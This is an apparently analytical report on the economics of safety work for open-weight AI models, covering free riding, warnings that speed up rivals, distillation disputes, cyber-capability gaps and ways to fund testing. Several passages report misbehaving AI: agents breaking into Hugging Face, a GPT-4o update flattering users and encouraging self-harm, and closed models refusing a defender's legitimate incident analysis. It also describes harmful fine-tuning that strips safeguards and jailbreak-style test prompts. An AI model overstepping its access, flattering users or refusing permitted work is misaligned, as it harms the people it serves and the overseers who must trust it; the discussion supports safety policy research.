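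A simple comparison of open and closed developers cannot isolate the effect of sharing, because the two groups also differ in size, income and country. A better approach would be to follow one developer that changes its policy or releases both kinds of model, such as OpenAI. Its worst-case study of gpt-oss suggests that openness can give a developer a reason to do more testing. The same developer might still cut back on research that it expected others to publish, and a single figure for its safety spending would not show the two changes separately.

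## Why do some developers pay for safety work that rivals can use?

OpenAI paid for its worst-case study of gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines later used the same framework for free. Some companies may contribute because their staff believe in the work. A developer can also benefit from its own safety work in ways that free riders do not.

### What a contributor gets back

Economists call two products complements if demand for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reports that Thinking Machines does not aim to make money from its model Inkling. The company's revenue comes from Tinker, its fine-tuning service, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. The blogger Willison notes that the company presents Inkling as a strong base for customising on Tinker, not as a frontier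 model.

Safety work on Inkling probably helps sell Tinker. A cautious business is more likely to build on a model that outsiders have tested, and a scandal involving Inkling could drive away paying customers. Thinking Machines also expects each new defence to let it release models that were previously too risky, so it would have more to offer even if somebody else invented the defence.

The company's safety statement ends by inviting readers to join its safety team, so publishing may also help with recruitment. Thinking Machines Lab awards its research grants as Tinker credits, so recipients learn to do safety research on its product. Some may later become customers or employees.

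Publishing can also give a developer influence over standards. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the company's testing method, which outside experts reviewed, as "a step forward in setting new safety standards for open-weight models". If other developers adopt a method, its inventor already has the staff and software to use it.

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) finds similar motives in earlier research on software. Firms gave programs away mainly to attract users to related products that they sold, but also to set standards, show off their technical skill and learn from users. These motives seem to weaken when a developer is ahead. In Habibi's own data, a developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a language model openly for every 10 points by which the model beat the best open one on a 100-point test.

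These findings are about releasing models, not safety research, but a developer that stops releasing weights also stops sharing the safety training in them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta released its Llama models openly through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. An open version, Muse Spark Open, came later.

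### The private-collective model

In 2003 the innovation researchers Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh proposed a more general explanation of why people pay to create things and then give them away. Economists had mostly described two ways of funding innovation. Either a firm pays for research and uses patents, copyright or secrecy to keep the returns, or the public pays and everyone can use the results. Open-source software fits neither, because programmers and companies spend their own time and money on something that anyone can use. Von Hippel and von Krogh called this private-collective innovation.

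*Private-Collective Innovation and the Fragility of Knowledge Sharing* (Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger, 2006) lists several benefits that programmers get from contributing to shared software and that people who only download it do not. Contributors solve technical problems of their own, learn from one another, gain a reputation, and get many people to test their code.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a content filter costs $3 million to build and is worth $2 million to every developer that has it. No developer would build it for that value alone. If building it also brings the builder $1.5 million in new skills and extra sales, the builder gains $0.5 million overall. But it would gain $2 million if a rival built the filter instead, so it still has a reason to wait. Building is better than waiting, whatever its rivals do, only if the extra benefits exceed $3 million.

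Some developers share safety tools that they first built for their own use. According to TechInformed, OpenAI based its free gpt-oss-safeguard filters on Safety Reasoner, a tool it already used internally, so it had probably paid for much of the work before deciding to share it. Discord, SafetyKit and other organisations gave early feedback, which may have helped OpenAI improve its own filtering.

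Other safety work does less for the developer itself. A programmer who fixes a bug has often suffered from it, but a developer that removes knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model mainly protects other people. Its return then has to come mostly from reputation and sales, so it is likely to favour work that customers notice, such as a filter that blocks abuse, over a long experiment that finds nothing wrong.

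Rivals can also use safety work without giving anything back. Some open-source licences require people who distribute a modified program to share their changes. OpenAI released gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines released Inkling, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such requirement, so a competitor can build a closed product on either model.

The private-collective model is also better at explaining how sharing continues than how it begins. Gächter and colleagues point out that it assumes an active community already exists. Open-source programmers may feel obliged to return a favour, but whoever contributes first cannot count on getting anything back.

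### Reasons to keep quiet

Publishing can make it easier for customers to leave. Xu and colleagues observe that when a developer publishes tools for adapting its model, customers who switch to a competitor can reuse part of their evaluation process. A free safety test could have the same effect, since a business that has learned to run it on one model can easily run it on another.

A laboratory's warning about a dangerous capability helps defenders, but it may also prompt a rival to speed up its research, as Ding argues in "When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals". The rival cannot see how advanced the laboratory is, so it must use the warning to judge whether speeding up is worthwhile.

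In Ding's numerical example, if the rival speeds up after a warning, it gains 4 units when the laboratory is advanced, because the rival can still catch up and win some of the market. The rival loses 6 units when the laboratory is not advanced, so speeding up is worthwhile only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least 60%. Among laboratories with evidence of danger, 70% are advanced, so if all of them published, the rival would always speed up.

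But an advanced laboratory loses more when the rival speeds up (3 units, compared with 1 for a less advanced laboratory). Suppose that publishing a warning gains either laboratory 4 units, and that the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The expected loss is then about 1.8 units for the advanced laboratory and 0.6 for the other. If checking and preparing the evidence uses up 3 units, the less advanced laboratory publishes and the advanced one stays silent, although both have the same evidence of danger.

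Preparation costs vary, so some advanced laboratories publish a warning and others stay silent. Enough stay silent that the share of advanced laboratories among those that warn falls from 70% to 60%. At 60%, the rival neither gains nor loses on average by speeding up, which is why it does so only some of the time.

One possible remedy is to subsidize reporting. The table shows what happens in Ding's example when a larger subsidy raises the benefit of publishing from 4 units to 7.

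| | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report the danger | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories that report the danger | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, compared with no warnings | −0.024 percentage points | +0.077 percentage points |

The larger subsidy produces more warnings, but each is more likely to make the rival speed up. This is because, if the rival's behaviour did not change, the subsidy would bring in relatively more advanced laboratories and make speeding up more profitable. With a benefit of 7, the extra danger outweighs the help to defenders, and the world would be safer with no warnings. An official who checked only the number and accuracy of the warnings would think the subsidy had worked.

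A small subsidy helps in this example. Accident risk is lowest when the benefit of publishing is about 2.5 units, and warnings do more harm than good when it is above about 5.

In the model, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident when developers get no outside reward for publishing them. An accident would hurt the developer too, so it publishes a warning only if the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Outside rewards, which Ding says include publicity, weaken this safeguard. A developer hoping for a better reputation may therefore publish warnings that do more harm than good.

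In the example, if laboratories can also inform defenders without the rival finding out, the share of public warnings that speed up the rival drops from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange might not have this effect, because its members compete with one another.

Nobody has measured how often real warnings speed up rivals. Ding discusses Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gave trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but public records do not show whether the announcement affected OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic had also published test scores, so rivals did not have to guess its progress from the warning.

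The argument probably matters more while a model is still private, when a warning could help defenders prepare, than after its weights are released, when rivals can download it and measure its abilities directly. The argument also concerns evidence of danger, which many safety methods don't necessarily provide. A better way to filter training data, for example, may help rivals, but it doesn't necessarily reveal that its inventor is close to a breakthrough.

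### What open-weight developers have published

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss "but without presenting comparable evaluations". All three work for the think tank CFG. The developers' main disclosures are uneven:

| Developer and model | Safety work that it made public |
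|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | A study of biology and hacking abilities after harmful retraining; later, free content filters |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Summaries of internal and outside tests, including tests with the refusals removed |
| Meta, Code World Model | Biology and hacking results alongside those of three other open models, without harmful retraining |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No safety evaluations by mid-2025, then a safety assessment that September |
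| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Free content filters, called Qwen3Guard |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking results with and without data filtering |

CFG's criticism is fair if "comparable" means a study like OpenAI's. DeepSeek's assessment of R1, published in its Nature article about the model, mainly tested how R1 handled harmful requests. OpenAI had gone further by using training to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could.

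Chinese developers do contribute, however. Any developer can use Alibaba's filters. Most safety reports give only the finished model's score, but Moonshot also tested a version without the filtering, which gave other developers some idea of how much they would gain from filtering too. The comparison covers only hacking, and it does not show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by retraining the model.

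American developers are inconsistent too. Meta published detailed estimates for Code World Model but had generally given none for its much more widely used Llama models. Meta also makes Llama Guard, a free content filter. Thinking Machines recommends adding such a filter to Inkling and names Llama Guard as an example, so it can direct users to another company's work instead of building its own.

If a developer publishes few safety results, a competitor may publish results about its models. Thinking Machines' model card for Inkling compares nine models on FORTRESS, a safety test that includes prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Inkling scored 78.0% on these prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 65.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%. On StrongREJECT, another test of how models respond to harmful requests, all nine scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, so a reader who saw only those scores would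 think the models almost equally safe. Thinking Machines chose which tests to include, which gives its rivals a reason to publish their own results.

Documentation also seems to depend heavily on who made the model. Chae and colleagues found that safety wording in model cards was more closely associated with who developed the model than with its popularity or technical features. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly developers documented their models. They attribute the differences to "arbitrary developer-level choices". Some of the pattern may come from developers reusing the same text on every card.

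*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists five safety techniques to look for in developers' reports: careful selection of training data, training that resists tampering, tests of tampered models, staged release, and ways to trace a model's origin. The developers in the table have focused on different ones. Moonshot selected its training data carefully, while OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested tampered models. Different models may need different precautions, but this variety makes it hard to say what a responsible developer is expected to publish.

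### Would developers give if others did?

Economists use public-goods games to study whether people contribute when free riders can benefit. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets only 0.4 back. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with 32 tokens instead of 20, but each could do better by keeping their own tokens while the others contribute.

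Many players are conditional cooperators, who give if they expect others to give. When the same group plays repeatedly, contributions usually fall. Suppose three players in a group of four start by giving 10 tokens each, then match the average that the other three gave in the previous round, while the fourth never gives anything. The three cooperators' contributions fall to 6.7 tokens each, then 4.4, then 3.0, although none of them set out to free ride.

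Gächter and colleagues designed a two-person game to model the choice between sharing and concealing knowledge, and ran it with 228 students at the universities of St. Gallen and Zurich. If both players shared, each received 30 points, and if both concealed, each received 10. If only the first player shared, the first received 10 points and the second received 30 plus a bonus of 0, 10, 20 or 30. The bonus represented the profit from using both players' knowledge in a private product. If only the second player shared, the first could earn a similar bonus.

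When second players got no bonus for concealing, about 73% of them shared if the first player had shared. That fell to between 20% and 29% when their bonus was 10 points, depending on the first player's bonus, and to between 10% and 14% when it was 30. First players seemed to anticipate this. 84% of first players shared when neither player had a bonus, but only 17.5% did when both bonuses were 30.

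Purely selfish second players would never share when concealing paid more, so some of these students evidently cared about fairness or the total payoff. But even a small reward for concealing changed most students' choices. The students played 16 versions of the game without learning what their partners had done, so the experiment cannot show whether sharing would have declined over time.

These results apply only loosely to companies. The students earned an average of about 15 Swiss francs, and sharing cost them only the bonus they gave up. A developer has to pay staff to do safety research and prepare it for publication, and it answers to investors. In Gächter and colleagues' theory, any direct cost of sharing makes concealment the only stable outcome for selfish players. But companies deal with each other for years, can sign contracts, and may be criticized publicly if they contribute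 nothing.

Conditional cooperation also requires people to know what others have given. Tokens are easy to count, but developers do not publish their safety budgets, and it is hard to compare a free content filter with a worst-case study. A developer that wanted to match its rivals' efforts would not know how much to spend.

### A norm or separate habits?

A contribution norm is a shared expectation about how much safety work a developer should do and publish. There are signs of one for testing altered models. Thinking Machines followed OpenAI's framework, Meta has said it plans to include malicious retraining in future assessments, and Özcan and colleagues criticised DeepSeek and Alibaba for falling short of OpenAI's example.

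These signs come mostly from three American companies and a European think tank. There is little evidence that developers lose users by ignoring the expectation. Chae and colleagues' results suggest that people download poorly documented models about as readily as well-documented ones. Chinese models also became the most popular on Hugging Face while their developers' safety reporting was still patchy.

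The evidence so far fits separate company habits better than an industry norm. Each developer tends to publish the safety work that suits its products, staff and commercial plans, and it can stop publishing when those change. Thinking Machines has promised a more detailed framework covering evaluations, access to its models and the conditions under which it would halt a release. If competitors adopted similar rules and followed them even when that delayed a profitable release, the evidence for a norm would be much stronger.

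## Who gains and who pays once the weights are out?

Developers of open and closed models use each other's safety work, usually without paying for it. Many of the harms from an open release fall on people who neither made the model nor chose to use it.

### Who uses whose safety work?

Open-weight developers benefit from methods that closed laboratories and government institutes have funded. Thinking Machines, for example, borrowed OpenAI's framework for worst-case testing. A business can also put OpenAI's free gpt-oss-safeguard filters in front of any model, including one from Alibaba or Mistral, and OpenAI earns nothing directly from that use. Companies building on closed models can likewise use free safety filters from IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba.

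Public money has also supported research on filtering training data. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, published a way to remove text about biological threats before training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The filtered models resisted thousands of steps (small adjustments to the weights) of harmful fine-tuning, while defences added after training have usually failed within several hundred steps. But the method discarded many harmless documents, and a filtered model could still answer dangerous questions if someone gave it a relevant textbook or scientific paper.

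Any developer can copy this method but may not get the same result. OpenAI found that a version of data filtering did little for gpt-oss. Model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing it used, so other developers can't easily learn from such a failure. Moonshot's data filtering for K3.1 Pro follows the same general idea, though Moonshot could have thought of it independently.

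Closed developers benefit from outsiders' work too. EleutherAI maintains lm-eval-harness, free software for running many tests on a language model. Tan and colleagues call it a de facto industry standard, and closed developers can use it instead of writing their own.

Research on altering models, which is easiest with open weights, has also exposed weaknesses in closed ones. Several studies that *Open Technical Problems* cites found that harmful fine-tuning also works through the services that let customers adapt closed models. The companies that sell those services learned about this weakness in their own products for free.

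### Does community work enrich closed firms?

Tan and colleagues argue that the tests, tools, datasets and fine-tuning methods that volunteers contribute often benefit large firms with little commitment to openness. Contributors may think they are building something shared when they are helping to concentrate power.

Their main example is software development. Many open-source programmers now use AI coding agents, and the cheapest way to get the best ones is usually a subscription that works only through the AI company's own program. That program can record what the programmer asked for, which answers they rejected and how they fixed the mistakes. The company gains valuable training data, while the public gets only the finished code.

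When a closed firm uses a free test suite, the volunteers lose nothing. The coding example is more troubling because part of the record of how people solved a problem used to appear in public discussions. If that record now goes to one company, other developers can't learn from it.

Open weights also make independent research easier. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. One AISI team's work partly depends on access to weights, which most closed developers do not give outsiders.

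Open-weight models can save researchers a lot of money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the cost of a long simulated cyberattack at advertised prices. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A researcher with $10,000 could pay for about 118 runs with Opus or 8,400 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far into the attack. Criminals can use the open-weight models at the same low prices.

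Independent researchers still face obstacles when weights are free. Some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to refrain from legal action against researchers who test their safeguards in good faith. Volunteer researchers may also benefit little from their own findings, since a well-funded laboratory can use them more quickly.

### The dispute over training on closed models' outputs

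Closed developers also complain about copying through distillation, in which another developer trains its model on their model's answers and so acquires some of its skill without repeating all the work. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. But a developer that sells answers has to let customers see them, so keeping the weights private does not fully protect what the model has learned.

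In 2026 the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek had faced a similar accusation over R1. Its researchers told the reviewers of their Nature article that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its underlying model had been trained on web pages, which can include text written by other companies' AI.

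The dispute is hard to settle because people post chatbots' answers online, and a developer that trains on the web will absorb some of a closed laboratory's work without setting out to copy it. A similarity between two models therefore doesn't show whether the developer collected answers deliberately.

The Decoder links the accusation against Moonshot to Kimi K3's weak hacking results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models in a joint British and American test. Distillation could explain this if closed models refuse much hacking work and so provide few examples to copy. But Moonshot may also have given K3 little training in hacking. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, did far better on Moonshot's own test after further training. K3's low score is therefore weak evidence of distillation.

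If the accusation is right, Anthropic unwillingly paid for part of a model that Moonshot gives away. Moonshot would not automatically have copied Anthropic's safety measures. Copied answers may include some refusals, but they don't include the filters and monitoring that Anthropic runs around its model.

### Who deals with misuse and mistakes?

OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems*. If a serious fault appears in that model, its users and the people harmed by its use will have to deal with much of the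 problem themselves.

The same paper describes 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. Several of them concern tools that deployers, hosting firms and investigators need.

Downstream deployers can weaken a model's safety by accident. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, such as answering questions about a company's products, can make a model more willing to comply with dangerous requests. A careful deployer therefore has to test the model again, but researchers have not agreed on standard tests for altered models. The deployer may also be using a version that several strangers have modified, any of whom could have planted a hidden behaviour. In theory, a developer could supply a cryptographic proof of how it trained the model, but producing one for a large model currently takes far too much computing.

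Hosting firms have to find harmful models among a very large number of uploads, which Hugging Face struggles to do reliably. Testing every model would take a lot of computing, particularly if the testers also had to try altering each one. Tracing how the models on the site descend from one another would take millions of comparisons with current methods, which do not handle models made by merging several others.

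A developer can put a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into a model, but ordinary changes such as compressing or fine-tuning the model can make many current watermarks undetectable. It is then harder for police to trace a harmful model and for victims to show who was responsible. This problem is already serious for images, because altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The burden falls on the children in such images, their families and the police, and no developer's safety budget includes it.

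Developers could prevent some of this before release, but few report doing so. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight models released in 2025:

| Safety technique | Models whose documentation mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
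| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Ways to trace the model's origin | None |

A developer may use a technique without reporting it, and some of these techniques do not yet work well. Even a model that withstands thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars. A developer that invested heavily in tamper resistance might therefore spare potential victims little harm.

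### What does a gap of four to seven months give defenders?

Defenders get some warning because the strongest hacking abilities have so far appeared first in closed models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

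AISI used two kinds of test. In one, models attempted 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five tries at each. In the other, they had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well as the open-weight one and compared their release dates. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes a later comparison for K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks with stronger security.

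| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to launch, 5 to the release of the weights |

Other measurements give similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI finds that the gap across abilities in general has averaged four months since January 2026.

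The evidence for a gap of several months is stronger than the evidence that it has narrowed. AISI's earlier estimate came from internal tests, and its July results for whole attacks relied on only a few simulated networks with no human defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not try to maximize their performance. It thinks the gap has broadly held since July, but open-weight models have become more capable in that time. K3.1 Pro matches a much stronger closed model than GLM-5.2 did.

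A defender with access to a leading closed model can search for flaws before attackers get similar help from a model without safeguards. But finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Someone has to confirm the flaw is real, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fix. A bank may do this within days, while a small hospital with old equipment may take much longer.

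Most of these costs fall on people who had no part in the release. Security teams pay for closed models and for the staff who interpret the results. Software maintainers, some of them volunteers, write the fixes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic protection and AI-assisted defence, which they have to pay for themselves. Taxpayers fund AISI's tests, which defenders can use to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare.

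The US government has taken on some of the coordination. In July 2026 it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found with AI, verifies them and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly those flaws get fixed. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the interval defenders use.

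### When does withholding a model help?

The interval is also less useful to defenders who cannot get a suitable closed model. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried closed models through commercial services, but these refused requests that contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private. Zhipu had paid to develop the model, and Hugging Face could use it without permission.

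Commey uses cases like this to ask whom a developer delays by withholding a powerful model. Skilled attackers might steal a similar model, train one on a closed model's answers, or use a model released abroad. Small defenders may have none of these options, or may take longer to use them.

The analysis begins with the average time each group needs to find an adequate substitute. Commey assumes 1.05 years for skilled attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. These correspond to rates (λ) of 0.95 and 0.70 a year. If release makes the model available to everyone at once, the expected ability it adds to a group after t years is:

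Added ability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), then after one year release has added 0.39 units to skilled attackers and 0.50 to defenders. Withholding the model would therefore have held defenders back more than skilled attackers.

Release gives low-skilled attackers nearly the full unit of ability, because they have almost no chance of finding a substitute by themselves. Skilled attackers can also gain more than defenders if defenders find substitutes much faster. At rates of 1.5 a year for defenders and 0.2 for skilled attackers, release adds 0.82 units to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders.

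A developer can also give selected defenders early access before releasing the weights. Early access gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is:

Chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the skilled attackers' rate, and T is the length of early access in years. In Commey's main example, μ = 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average. With five months of early access, similar to AISI's gap, the formula gives a 55% chance. If deployment takes a year on average, the chance falls to 29%. Longer early access helps only up to a point, because attackers may find a substitute in the meantime.

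Commey then estimates harm from the gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities:

Gap = Δ₀ + q_S X_S − (q_D + ηn) X_D

Δ₀ is the starting gap. X_S becomes 1 when skilled attackers have the ability, and X_D becomes 1 when defenders have it. The term ηn is the extra protection from having many defenders who know different software, languages and local systems. With Commey's main numbers, once both groups have the ability, the gap is 0.10 under controlled access. After a release with safeguards it is −0.16, which favours defenders because many more of them take part.

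Finally, Commey combines this harm with the other effects of release:

Welfare = discounted benefits − discounted harm − irreversible losses

The benefits of open weights include privacy, competition and freedom from dependence on one provider. The harms include misuse by low-skilled attackers and the effect of the gap. Discounting gives less weight to benefits and harms further in the future. Some losses are irreversible because nobody can recall the weights.

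Commey scored four release policies with the main numbers, then with 2,048 other combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Score with the main numbers | Share of combinations in which it scored best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, then open release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

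Removable safeguards do well because they still stop some casual misuse. The main example assumes they prevent 62% of such misuse and make defenders' work 13% less effective. Controlled access does best when misuse by low-skilled attackers is severe and skilled attackers are slow to find a substitute.

Commey chose the ranges rather than estimating them from data, so the percentages are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access came first in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. Researchers have not measured how long either group takes to find a substitute, how much release adds to casual misuse, or how quickly access leads to working protection. AISI's gap compares models' release dates rather than when attackers or defenders can use them, so it does not supply those times.

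In the model, attackers and defenders also find substitutes independently. In practice, both may be waiting for another company to release comparable weights. Skilled attackers and defenders could then download them on the same day, and much of the attackers' supposed advantage would disappear. Defenders could still be slower to use the weights. For example, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised processors, which a small organisation is unlikely to own. When Commey added such delays, immediate release with safeguards beat early access only if defenders could use the released model sooner than skilled attackers.

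The case for release is clearest when a hostile government already has an equally good model. Withholding another one does not reduce that government's abilities, but it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. In Commey's model, release is then better if:

Yearly gains in benefits and defence − yearly added misuse > ρ × irreversible loss

Here ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. Suppose release brings $50 million a year in benefits and better defence, and $36 million a year in added misuse. At that rate, the net gain of $14 million a year has a present value of $40 million, so release is worthwhile only if the expected irreversible loss is below $40 million. Release can be a mistake even when the most dangerous attacker gains nothing, because of what other attackers do.

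### Why might a developer make the wrong choice?

Commey's welfare comparison includes everyone, but a developer compares its own profit with the part of the harm that it has to pay for:

Developer's payoff = profit − χ × harm

χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears. If χ is 0.1, for example, the developer pays 10 cents for each dollar of harm.

A developer may restrict a model too much because controlled access brings in subscriptions, data about how people use the model and customers who find it hard to leave. Suppose that opening a model would cost its developer $30 million in profit but prevent $40 million of harm, because many more defenders could use it. If χ is 0.1, preventing that harm saves the developer only $4 million, so it keeps the model closed. Customers might have kept most of the $30 million in lost profit, in which case society would have gained from release.

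This can happen even when the developer believes that restriction is safer. A company that profits from controlled access has little reason to check whether it is delaying defenders more than attackers. But the profit does not prove the safety argument wrong, since restriction may both earn money and prevent harm.

A developer may also release too freely. Open weights can attract customers, shape standards and undercut a competitor that charges for a similar model. If release would add $30 million to the developer's profit and cause $200 million of harm to other people, a developer with a χ of 0.1 bears $20 million of the harm and still gains $10 million, so it would release the model despite the much larger total harm. Stronger liability would raise χ, which would discourage this kind of release and give the developer of a closed model more reason to care about harm that wider access could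 prevent.

Moonshot showed some concern for harm to others by limiting K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the limits amid growing fear of AI-powered attacks. Moonshot may also have wanted to protect its reputation. Even with the limits, defenders have to prepare for attacks that use a stronger freely available model than before.

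Moonshot's timing also left defenders little chance to prepare. It opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Even if Moonshot had reserved those eleven days for selected defenders, their chance of a head start would have been only 7% under Commey's formula with its main input values. A longer wait would have helped defenders more, but Moonshot would have borne the commercial cost and received little of the benefit.

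## How could the cost be shared more widely?

Waiting longer to release Kimi K3's weights would have cost Moonshot money, while most of the benefit would have gone to defenders elsewhere. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several ways to divide such costs differently. The table compares these proposals by who pays, who benefits without paying, whether they reach developers abroad, and whether they keep evaluators independent. Reaching developers abroad matters because Chinese firms make most of the leading open-weight models, while most of the proposals are American or European.

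| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who benefits without paying? | Does it reach developers abroad? | Are evaluators independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing institutes | Taxpayers | Developers, deployers and users everywhere | Yes, if they release weights that an institute can download | Of companies, yes; of governments, no |
| Voluntary industry fund | Member companies and donors | Anyone who can use the published research | They can use the results but need not contribute | Partly, since no single company controls the money |
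| Industry standards body | Probably its members | Developers that copy its standards | Only if they choose to join | Doubtful without outside oversight |
| Audits under the White House Accord | Each company that signed | Customers and the public, if they learn the results | No | Weakly, since each company hires its own auditor |
| European Union rules | Mainly developers of the largest models | People outside the EU, and developers that rely on a model already assessed | Yes, if they offer a model in the EU | Partly, since some models need outside testers |
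| Safe harbour from lawsuits | Developers that seek certification, and victims who lose the right to sue | Users of certified models | Only if they fear lawsuits in that country | It depends on who pays the certifier |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Potential victims, and uninsured developers that use the insurer's research | Only if a court or regulator can reach them | Fairly, since the insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk |

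### Publicly funded testing

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that governments should pay for tests of advanced AI as they pay for other scientific measurement. They propose public institutes like America's NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The institutes would write and maintain test suites, and would be legally insulated from the companies whose models they test.

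Their case depends on how quickly tests wear out. In their model, a question's power to tell the best AI models apart is:

Power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because almost every leading model passes much easier questions and fails much harder ones. The term z, between 0 and 1, measures how much the question has leaked or developers have trained their models to do well on it. A question therefore loses value as models improve, even if nobody leaks it.

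For a whole test suite, the value next year is:

Next year's value = (1 − δ) × this year's value + new questions

δ is the share of the value that disappears in a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suite is worth 100 units and loses 40% a year. The institute has to add 40 units of new questions every year just to keep up. If AI progress speeds up and the loss rises to 60%, it has to add 60 units, and each question must be harder than the ones it replaces. A single large grant would pay for a good suite that soon became useless, so an institute would need a permanent budget.

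Hard questions are expensive because few experts can write them. In Esposito and Zhang's pay data, more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour for AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1 than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This fits the claim that the right experts are scarce, but the data cover many tasks besides writing tests, and micro1's business is supplying such experts. The pay figures also don't measure how much a good test is worth to the public.

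The institutes would keep their current questions secret but publish their procedures, including who governs them, how they choose experts, how they check for leaks and when they retire old questions. Open-weight models suit this approach because an institute can run them on its own machines without showing the developer the questions.

An institute doesn't need a developer's permission to test released weights, so public testing reaches foreign developers better than most of the alternatives, though usually only after release. British and American government testers have already assessed Kimi K3. Its developer, Moonshot, got this for free, while British and American taxpayers paid for it. The institutes could charge developers a fee, but a foreign developer could refuse to pay, and an institute that relied on fees would have a reason to please the developers it tests.

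A publicly funded institute depends on politicians. CAISI, for example, can receive at most $10 million for 2026, and Congress could give it less next year.

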